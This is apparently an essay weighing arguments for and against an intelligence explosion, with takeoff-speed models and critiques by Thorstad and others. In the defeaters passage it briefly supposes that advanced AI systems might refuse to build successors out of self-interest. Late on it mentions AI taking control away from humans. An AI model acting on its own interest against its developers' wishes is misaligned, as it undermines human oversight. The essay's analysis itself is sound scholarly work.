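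Nothing in the argument so far implies that this would happen quickly. A series of ever more intelligent systems could take ten thousand years. Chalmers therefore adds a separate premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains. If each generation is also twice as fast as the one before, the time between generations keeps halving, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near them.

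His conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. War might destroy the necessary industry, or energy might run short. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. AI+ systems might also refuse to build successors, perhaps because they see that doing so would not be in their interest.

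Chalmers thought a lack of will or active prevention was the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. But when he raised the possibility at the West Point military academy that governments might prevent one, the cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try, since a foreign power might then get there first. A single AI+ strongly motivated to create greater AI+ could also be enough to cause an explosion, provided it came before any others that might restrain it.

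The argument therefore establishes that if proportionality holds for enough generations, and nobody stops the process, there will be superintelligence. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the series ends. But Chalmers has little direct evidence that it would not end early, and he claims only that the hypothesis should be taken very seriously.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom tried to supply what Chalmers's series lacks, an account of how quickly each improvement would follow the last. In *Superintelligence*, he proposed this equation:

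rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. Bostrom says the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure both quantities. It is still useful because it separates how hard the improvements will be from how much effort will go into them.

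Recalcitrance often rises because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first. But it can also fall, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. Bostrom expected high recalcitrance for most ways of making humans more capable. Better diets and schooling have already delivered most of their benefits in rich countries, and all efforts to improve organizations together raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. For several reasons, he thought recalcitrance for AI might drop at around the human level.

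One missing insight might be holding back AI progress. If everything else is ready when somebody finds it, AI could jump from below the human level to far above it. Progress could also be hard to see. Bostrom imagines a system with two parts, one that uses specialized tricks and one that reasons generally. As long as the general part gives worse answers than the specialized part, improving it has no visible effect. Once its answers are better, the whole system starts improving quickly.

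A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that only the missing insight would actually make improvement easier, because in the hidden-progress story improvement was never as hard as it looked. The commenter added that one could tell the missing-insight story about any research project, but that it rarely comes true on a large scale.

Bostrom's next reason concerned content, meaning what a system knows rather than how it thinks. He imagined a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but as fast as TextRunner, a research program that worked with 500 million web pages. Within a few weeks it would master everything in the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent.

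Language models instead learned from a large part of the internet on the way to their present abilities, so they won't have a large store of unread text to learn from when they reach human level. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 6* had asked why a system able to read that fast would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read.

Hardware was the simplest reason to expect an intelligence explosion. Twice the money buys roughly twice the computers, which can run twice as many copies of a program. If the first human-level AI ran on a personal computer, its owners could give it thousands of times as much hardware for about a million dollars. Custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom acknowledged that this expansion would cost more if the first such system came from a large project using expensive supercomputers, which is much closer to how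 companies build AI today. Part of his argument still applies, because a company that has trained a model on a huge cluster can use the same machines to run many copies of it.

Bostrom also discussed whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain into software. The first emulation would require enormous advances in scanning brains and interpreting the images. After that, the work would be mostly programming, which might be much easier. Engineers could simplify the simulated neurons or add more of them. Managers could copy their best worker, run the copies at different speeds, and train each in a different field. Bostrom expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, to plummet at first and then perhaps rise again as people used up the obvious improvements. No one has built AI this way, so the scenario is weak evidence about the systems that companies are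 building now.

Several of these reasons involve what Bostrom calls an overhang, a stock of computers or knowledge that becomes useful all at once. An overhang can be used only once, so it might explain a sudden jump, but not growth that keeps accelerating over a thousandfold increase in intelligence. Bostrom relied mainly on rising optimization power to explain that sustained acceleration.

Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort applied to improving a system, to rise in two phases. First, investors and researchers would rush to work on a system once it reached the human level. Later, the system would pass the crossover, after which its improvement would come mainly from its own work, and each gain in capability would also increase the effort going into the next. This could produce a fast or moderate takeoff even if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, stayed constant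 or rose slightly.

Grace was unconvinced by the first phase. In *Superintelligence 6*, she compared the rate of progress in renewable energy technologies with public spending on them, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, and found surprisingly little relationship between the two. She also used Google to show how demanding the crossover is. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is far too weak to cause an explosion, and it becomes powerful only when a product does most of the work of improving itself.

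AI is a better candidate for this than a search engine, because AI could take over research itself. Bostrom gives a strong reason to expect acceleration if that happens. He doesn't show that a system near the human level would be close to the crossover, or that enough additional people and money would go into improving it to get it there quickly.

### A thousandfold in eighteen months

Bostrom's figures of 7.5, 17.9 and 18 months come from a numerical example. It starts before the crossover, when the human effort applied to the system is constant and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. That rate is roughly in line with Moore's law (here, the doubling of computing power per dollar) combined with advances in software.

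In this example, a given amount of effort always raises the system's capacity by the same percentage. The same percentage is a larger absolute gain when capacity is larger, so each additional unit of capacity takes less effort than the one before. Recalcitrance is therefore proportional to 1/I, where I is the system's capacity.

Bostrom then lets the system contribute its own effort, in proportion to its capacity. Set I = 1 at the crossover, when the system contributes as much as its human designers. Their effort stays constant, so the total effort is proportional to 1 + I. Dividing this by a recalcitrance proportional to 1/I gives

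dI/dt = kI(1 + I)

where k = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month, is the growth rate from human effort alone. To solve the equation, separate the variables and use I = 1 at t = 0, with t in months. This gives I/(1 + I) = e^(kt)/2, and therefore

I = e^(kt) / (2 − e^(kt))

The denominator reaches zero when e^(kt) = 2, which happens at exactly 18 months.

Growth does not look very explosive for most of that time. Capacity doubles after 7.5 months and is less than four times its starting value after a year. It reaches ten times the starting value at 15.5 months and a hundred times at 17.7. The next factor of ten takes a week, so capacity reaches a thousand times its starting value at 17.97 months (Bostrom's figure of 17.9 is slightly early) and becomes infinite less than a day later. The signs are even weaker before the crossover, since growth is only a tenth faster than with human effort alone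 when the system contributes a tenth as much effort as its designers.

The eighteen-month figure depends almost entirely on recalcitrance continuing to fall. The table below keeps the same human effort and the same growth rate at the crossover, and changes only what happens to recalcitrance afterwards.

| Recalcitrance as capacity grows | Equation | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | dI/dt = kI(1 + I) | 18 months |
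| Stays constant | dI/dt = k(1 + I) | about 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | dI/dt = k(1 + I)/I | over 2,000 years |

With constant recalcitrance, I = 2e^(kt) − 1, which grows exponentially but does not become infinite in finite time. In the long run, capacity doubles every 18 months, as it did when humans did all the work. The AI system's growing effort only maintains the old pace.

Bostrom also gives a constant-recalcitrance example, in which the system does all the work of improving itself and growth is again exponential. He notes that the doubling time could be extremely short, even seconds, if the improvements are software changes made at electronic speed. So exponential growth could still produce a fast takeoff. But the feedback loop itself gives no reason to expect a short doubling time, so that would need a separate argument.

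The most important assumption in the eighteen-month model is that each of ten successive doublings requires no more effort than the one before. Bostrom took this from the history of computing, but Thorstad points out that chipmakers kept Moore's law going only by greatly increasing their research. The model also assumes that a system's design ability grows in step with its capacity, which is close to Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

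Bostrom presented his equations only as illustrations and expected physical limits to end the growth. He used them to claim only that the feedback loop tends strongly to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. That claim is hard to deny, but it does not support his further conclusion that a takeoff lasting decades is improbable, because even a takeoff that the loop greatly speeds up could still last decades.

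### Yudkowsky on returns to reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as an investment. An AI system can use its intelligence to make its mind larger, faster or better designed, then use the added intelligence to do so again. He called the resulting gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and argued that an explosion depends on how large they are and how soon they arrive.

To explain why both matter, Yudkowsky described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new neutrons, and the total doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly only because some of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same 1.0006, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky used the reactor to show that the same return can produce a manageable process or an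 explosion, depending on the delay before reinvestment. He said he was not arguing by analogy.

This is why his takeoff scenario begins with steps that need no new chip factory. A gain of 0.1% an hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies the original sum more than 6,000 times in a year, far more than an investment that returns a hundredfold after a year.

Yudkowsky distinguished three outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each round of improvement returns less than the one before and the process dies out. This would happen if linear gains in intelligence required exponential increases in computing power, as many problems in computer science seem to. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, and no single system can do much alone. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", one system gets large returns quickly and pulls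 far ahead. His argument for an explosion drew mostly on evolution.

### What human evolution suggests

If intelligence became steeply harder to improve as it increased, each advance should have taken human ancestors far longer than the last. But by the rough figures Yudkowsky uses, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that it is hard to quantify how much more intelligent each species was, but brain size rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate over this period, and he thinks the record of tools, campfires and throats suited to speech looks similar.

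The growth of the human brain also implies that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, evolution should favor using the saved energy elsewhere, and the brain should shrink. Instead, as the brain's design improved, it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

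An opponent could object that natural selection would have favoured intelligence more strongly as human ancestors came to depend more on their wits, and that this could have hidden the growing difficulty of each improvement. Yudkowsky answers with standard population genetics. A mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading to the entire population, and when it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of size N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time about 875 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had fallen drastically, most would have disappeared, and human intelligence would have more or less stopped evolving.

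But s measures reproductive success, not intelligence. If everyone preferred the cleverest mate, a tiny gain in cleverness could bring many more children, and intelligence would keep evolving even as each mutation added less to it. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility and says one should reduce the estimate accordingly. This leaves a gap in the argument, because an AI system redesigning itself doesn't get this extra benefit from being slightly cleverer than its rivals.

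A selection effect might also make the evolution of intelligence look easier than it was, because only planets where it evolved have anyone to wonder about it. Yudkowsky discusses work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on this problem. If intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, then on planets where it evolves, those steps should be spread roughly evenly over the planet's history. Such a step is therefore unlikely to have fallen in the few million years between an ape-like ancestor and modern humans. An earlier step, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, may well have been extraordinarily improbable.

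Yudkowsky then "folds in" the evolutionary curve by considering an AI system that redesigns itself. Such a system would use each gain to make the next, whereas natural selection acted on brains from outside and did not improve as they did. He reasons that if natural selection got steady returns despite being slow and lacking foresight, a mind that uses its intelligence to improve itself should get explosive ones. Human engineers can already reach designs that evolution almost never finds. For example, freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can imagine the finished wheel before building any of it.

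Evolution is quite good evidence against the view that intelligence stops increasing somewhere below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, where an explosion would have to take place. Yudkowsky accepts that the benefits of larger brains may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals possibly had larger brains than modern humans. The trend he relies on may therefore have already ended in humans, though this could be because large heads make childbirth dangerous rather than because intelligence was getting harder to improve.

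He also argues that there seems to be a lot of room for improvement. Brain signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Humans also think inefficiently. For example, most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He sees no reason why improving intelligence should become sharply harder just above the human level.

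This shows that much better minds are physically possible, and it makes a barrier exactly at the human level unlikely. But even without such a barrier, self-improvement could stall if the difficulty of further improvement rises slightly faster at each stage than the system's ability to deal with it. A system that thinks a million times as fast may still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

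### Is past growth the best guide?

Hanson rejected this way of reasoning. Psychologists call a forecast based on similar past cases the "outside view" and one based on the details of the present case the "inside view". In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine each step, and the same holds for many other projects. Hanson based his own forecast of another jump in economic growth on past jumps, and saw no reason to expect one AI system to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He distrusted theories about unfamiliar things unless they had first proved useful for familiar ones.

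Yudkowsky answered with an idea from economics, the Lucas critique. For years, high inflation in the United States had coincided with low unemployment. When the Federal Reserve tried to take advantage of this by letting inflation rise, employers and workers changed their expectations and the relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, and that economists should model the behaviour that produces such patterns.

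Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, which describes how fast human engineers improved computers. He asked Kurzweil why the trend should continue unchanged once machines had a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as the machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates would match, and argued that if the engineers think faster, their products should improve faster too.

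He also complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past cases. Kurzweil extends Moore's law, Hanson looks at farming and industry, and another participant in these debates compared the singularity to religious beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. The outside view works well for Christmas shopping because this year's shopping is much like last year's, but it is much less reliable for something that differs from all the past cases more than they differ from one another.

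I think Yudkowsky wins this exchange, but his argument establishes less than he needs. The Lucas critique is a good reason not to extend old growth curves past the point where machines do the research, but it doesn't determine the shape of the new curve. If the difficulty of each improvement rises faster than the researchers' ability, growth will slow down, which would also break with the old trend. Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague qualitative predictions and that fitting complicated models to limited data leaves a lot of room for error. He proposed that researchers write down exact curves for the returns on reinvested intelligence and check which of them history has already ruled out.

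## The case that growth in AI will slow down

Earlier critics of the singularity hypothesis doubted that general intelligence was a real property, or that machines would reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad sets these objections aside and gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically until it is far above the human level. He then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not overcome these reasons. Thorstad's paper was published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, but a first version dates from 2022, so most of its evidence is older than today's AI systems.

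### Extraordinary claims need strong evidence

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it seems unlikely before anyone examines the particular evidence for it. Growth that stays exponential or hyperbolic through many orders of magnitude is unusual, so advocates of the singularity hypothesis have to do more than show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations support it. Thorstad thinks people should give the hypothesis little credence until advocates offer many excellent reasons for it.

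How low the prior should be depends on what one compares the hypothesis with. A commenter on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, compares the hypothesis with long-run economic growth, which some analysts think has been hyperbolic. The commenter does not find it extraordinary to expect this pattern to roughly continue. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of self-improving AI, cites similar work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that economic growth over the last million years sped up roughly in proportion to population size.

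Von Foerster's population formula described much the same pattern, and it stopped working about thirty years after he and his colleagues published it. So history contains both a very long stretch of hyperbolic growth and a sudden end to it. This is enough to keep the prior probability of the singularity hypothesis from being tiny, but not enough to make the hypothesis likely. The commenter also admits that a hyperbolic economy would not by itself imply an explosion in intelligence.

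### Good ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to catch. The rest are deeper and warier, so the time between catches grows from minutes to days.

In many fields, research has produced less per dollar over time. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

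The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working on it. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chipmaking therefore fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and by a factor of 41 for the whole US economy since the 1930s.

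Thorstad argues that research would also become less productive for AI systems, because the easy discoveries are made first no matter who does the research. He accepts that AI may handle large bodies of knowledge better than people do, which would remove one cause of the decline, but easy discoveries would still run out. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement would compound into a very large one over many rounds.

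The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find is good, and few advocates of the hypothesis deny it. But chip density kept doubling because the industry added researchers fast enough to make up for the harder problems. *Draft for comment*, an essay for readers outside economics, argues in its full title that ideas getting harder to find "does not imply stagnation". The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty, and in an intelligence explosion AI research would itself produce the researchers.

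Current models of self-improvement already include diminishing returns. Many of them start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and any positive β, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, as Thorstad says.

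Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and let AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, C. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. So L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate now rises whenever λ is greater than β, so progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Thorstad cites such models as admissions that research productivity falls, but he doesn't discuss the condition under which growth speeds up despite that fall.

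Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce but makes the next doubling take 1.5 times as much work. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before, and ten doublings, which multiply efficiency by about a thousand, take less than four times as long as the first. If each doubling instead makes the next take 2.5 times as much work, each takes a quarter longer than the one before, and ten take about 33 times as long as the first.

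Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips fall on the explosive side of this line. The eighteenfold decline took place over about 21 doublings of chip density, so each doubling made the next one only about 14% harder on average. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have kept accelerating. The figures for the whole economy fall on the other side. Productivity has grown only a few times over since the 1930s, so each doubling must have made the next one several times harder. Economists have to estimate the returns to research effort in AI software separately, because neither set of figures covers it.

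The step from computers to researchers is also open to doubt. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply to Thorstad with a model of this kind. A critic objected online that running a second copy of an AI system is nothing like hiring a second person, because people bring different training and ideas while copies share every blind spot. One of the two replied with an imaginary engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates, but one that could duplicate Ava would get the same talent every time, and the duplicates could retrain and develop their own ideas. The critic agreed about the first few Avas but predicted that a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory". This dispute is about the value of λ in the equation. Groupthink would lower it, but growth would still accelerate unless λ fell below β.

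### One bottleneck is enough

Thorstad takes his third reason from work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a process consists of ten steps that take equal time, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole process runs only ten times as fast. If AI instead makes the nine steps ten times faster, the whole process runs 5.3 times as fast.

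Many steps in AI self-improvement could be slow. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, and these may already be close to the best possible. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialized equipment and a lot of electricity, and nobody expects all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Thorstad first says that a bottleneck would slow the process, and later that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. The arithmetic supports the first claim, but it supports the second only in the sense that a fixed limit on speed ends acceleration. If AI could do 90% of the work instantly, research would still run ten times as fast as before. Forethought points out that this would mean a decade of ordinary progress every year, with many of the dangers of an explosion, even though the shape of the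 growth curve would not change. The limit also depends heavily on the size of the slow part, and if AI could do 99% of the work instantly, research would run a hundred times as fast.

Forethought makes the bottleneck argument more exact by using what it calls generation time, the time it takes to complete one round of AI improving AI. For intelligence to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds must fit before then, as they do in Yudkowsky's 1996 series. But if the rounds last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, even though they too shrink towards zero. And if rounds have a minimum length, intelligence cannot become infinite by any date, however much each round achieves.

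A minimum length for each round of AI improvement seems very likely. An AI system can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but developing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Forethought thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, become a very fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. Thorstad is therefore probably right that hyperbolic growth would not be sustained. But his argument doesn't establish how fast the exponential growth would be, and if it were fast enough, society could find it as hard to deal with as hyperbolic growth.

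### Physical limits

Thorstad illustrates his fourth reason with Moore's law. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them closer together takes so much energy that circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Most of the forecasters he cites expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s or thought it had already ended. Any other way of improving AI will eventually run into similar limits.

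Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that growth in AI has a limit. Forethought doubts that anyone who works on explosive growth models believes growth will actually become infinite. The dispute is about how high the limit is, and the possibilities are very far apart. Silicon chips can only improve so far, and neural networks may reach a limit well below what different algorithms could achieve. A shortage of training data could stop progress in a particular field near the human level, or even below it. At the other extreme, growth could continue until it is limited by the energy output of the Sun.

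The fact that growth must end somewhere therefore gives little support to either side. Yudkowsky's comparison of brain signals with the speed of light suggests that physics allows intelligence far above the human level, but that level may be out of reach for any system that people or their machines know how to build. In his paper *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, or that the limit is far beyond it.

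In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then flattens. They call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption and cite Thorstad on it. They also say nobody knows at what point the automation of AI research will start to flatten. Early growth on the curve looks the same whether the ceiling is twice the human level or a thousand times that level.

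### Exponential computing power, linear results

Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence has grown much less than computing power, whose huge growth advocates often point to. He relies mainly on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso 2022), which studied computer chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, users increased their computing power exponentially, while performance rose at best linearly.

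If intelligence grows linearly when computing power grows exponentially, then exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. Hyperbolic growth in intelligence would require still faster growth in computing power, though Thorstad does not calculate how much. He adds that the "scaling laws" of machine learning, which relate a model's error rate to its size, data and computing power, also show smaller gains than the proportional ones Chalmers's argument requires.

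A straight line on one scale, however, can be an exponential curve on another. The Elo ratings used in chess and Go are logarithmic, so every 400 points a player gains multiplies their odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year is therefore improving its odds exponentially, and Forethought says it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" is the better description. Scores that stop at 100% cause a similar problem. A forecasting system that goes from 99% to 99.9% accuracy gains less than one percentage point but eliminates nine tenths of its errors.

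This reply also works against the advocates, as Walsh observed in 2016, because exponential growth in intelligence depends just as much on the choice of scale. If neither side can say which scale is the natural one, Thompson, Ge and Manso's results can't show that intelligence grows slowly, and no chart of rising scores can show that it explodes. Thorstad fairly asks his opponents to name a better measure, and in a footnote he suggests one himself, a set of visual puzzles called ARC that tests how efficiently a system learns new skills. But scores on a fixed set of puzzles can't exceed 100%, so a test of this kind could not record a thousandfold gain.

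Models of explosive growth can avoid the problem by measuring how much research AI systems can do instead of how intelligent they are. More computing power may make each system only slightly more intelligent, but it also lets a company run more of them. The critic of *Rebooting the singularity* cited OpenAI's finding that accuracy rises linearly as computing power rises exponentially, and the reply was that extra AI researchers would work on different problems at the same time instead of all trying to get one answer right. The commenter on *Summary* argues similarly that AI could provide orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than humans do without being orders of magnitude more intelligent. This is less than Good and Chalmers had in mind, but it would still change the pace of research a great deal if large numbers of systems can make up for their limited ability, which they can't do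 on some problems.

### Chalmers's example and Bostrom's history

Thorstad uses these five reasons to test the two main philosophical arguments for the hypothesis. Chalmers argues from the small gap in ability between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that one example shows how steep a curve is at only one point, and that this example dates from before researchers had used up the easy ideas. Sceptics can agree that returns were high in the 1940s.

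He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design ability alone, but then it would no longer be obvious that the gap between Turing and an average person was small, or that the machines Turing designed could design anything themselves. These objections remove nearly all the support that Chalmers's example gave to the proportionality thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

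Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into two groups. Some describe believable improvements, such as more hardware or a larger library of training texts, without showing that they would lead to superintelligence. He notes that humanity has long had the Library of Congress, and it has taken us only so far. The other reasons, such as the idea that AI may lack only a single insight, restate the hope of an explosion without evidence.

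His most important criticism concerns the history behind Bostrom's eighteen-month model. Bloom and colleagues' figures show that the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, and doubling hardware does not double intelligence. He says that with both corrections, Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

The first correction makes surprisingly little difference. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more effort than the last, but it also added twice as many units of capacity, so the effort per added unit kept falling steeply. If Bostrom's equation includes that 14% increase and everything else stays the same, recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I^0.81 instead of 1/I, and the thousandfold gain takes about 23 months instead of 18.

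Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on the second correction, which is a more serious problem for Bostrom. Bostrom's model assumes that design work grows in step with capacity. Apart from the problem of duplicated work, that is reasonable if "capacity" means the number of AI researchers a company can run. Bostrom gives no evidence that it holds for intelligence. His equation may roughly describe an explosion in the amount of research, but he offers it as a model of how a mind becomes superintelligent.

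### Walsh's objections

In 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves". Several of his six objections overlap with Thorstad's. He argues that speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. He sees no reason why runaway growth should begin at the human level. He also notes that some problems will remain unsolvable however much computers improve. This last objection is weak, because human engineers have made rapid progress in AI despite facing the same mathematical limits, and an AI system only has to be better at research than they are to make faster progress.

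Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. A program that learns to recognize speech does not thereby learn to improve its own learning algorithm. Similarly, most people find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better learners in general.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, examined all six objections and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity was more likely than Walsh did. So they disagreed mostly about how much weight to give considerations that both accepted.

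### Which premises have aged

Some of what Walsh and Thorstad said about the state of AI is now out of date. Walsh wrote that progress in machine learning algorithms had not been especially rapid or easy, and Thorstad suggested that algorithms might be close to their best. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three every year for about a decade, and perhaps by a factor of six recently. Algorithms close to their limit would not keep improving at that rate. Some of this evidence was already available when Thorstad wrote.

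The expected slowdown in hardware has not been much of an obstacle either. Computing power per dollar still grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. But most of that increase comes from spending, which has been rising by a factor of 2.5 a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply spending more than nine thousand times. Thorstad's warning about running out of capital applies to this trend as much as to Moore's law.

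Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that improves exponentially. The research organization METR has since provided a candidate, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Forethought cautions that even a system with an infinite score might lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, because the score would show only perfect reliability at that kind of task.

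AI systems also now do real research. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, faster methods of multiplying matrices, and improved circuits for production chips. The last two make computers better at running AI, so Walsh's complaint that learning systems contribute nothing to their own improvement no longer holds. These results also suggest that gains that look linear on Thorstad's charts can add up to important abilities.

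A newer version of Walsh's objection is harder to dismiss. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that recent progress comes largely from training on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, such as mathematics and code. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished human papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. No automatic checker rewards choosing a good question or knowing when to start again, and AI may need both abilities to improve itself without human help. Nobody has shown that training can't produce them, so the experiment is evidence about the systems of 2026 but only weak evidence of a permanent limit.

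Bloom and colleagues' findings and the calculations about bottlenecks have held up better, because neither depended on what AI could do in 2022.

### Refutation or burden of proof

Thorstad called the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis "implausible" in his 2022 abstract and "undersupported" in the published one. The second word better describes what he establishes. Together with Forethought's point about generation time, his arguments come close to refuting the idea that intelligence will grow hyperbolically without limit. They also show that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has given good evidence for growth through many orders of magnitude. But all five reasons are compatible with a burst of accelerating progress that makes AI research ten or a hundred times as fast before it levels off. Thorstad still writes in the published paper that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should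 be uncontroversial", which goes well beyond his arguments.

In the discussion under *Summary*, one reader asked why growth had to be "sustained" to count as a singularity, when a few days of such a burst might be enough. The answer was that rapid growth which soon stops ends up like population growth between 1800 and 2000, impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate. The answer is correct about the traditional hypothesis, but the reader's threshold is more important for anyone worried about catastrophe, though passing human intelligence and taking control away from humans are two different events.

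Several philosophers have since moved to a more modest claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but says it is credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

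In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad called the weak version "an entirely different claim" and accused its defenders of using the word "weak" to back out of what people had said. He acknowledged that some critics had answered him with growth models, but said that he had more often seen them retreat to the weak version. He also said that when one looked closely for the arguments behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, they "really weren't there".

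Thorstad is right that the weak claim needs its own defence. If an argument relied on superpowers and a single unstoppable winner, its conclusion doesn't automatically follow from a tenfold speed-up. But it is reasonable to change a claim in response to criticism if the new claim is true, and his five reasons count much less against this one.

Some defenders argue instead that even a 1% chance of an outcome this important justifies acting. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in a 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He said in the interview that people should not care about very small probabilities, but admitted that it is hard to turn this into a theory of rational choice without creating other problems. However, 1% is not a very small probability. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. A sceptic's better answer is that advocates have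 to support even the 1% figure with evidence that AI research meets the conditions for acceleration.

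## How catastrophe could come without an intelligence explosion

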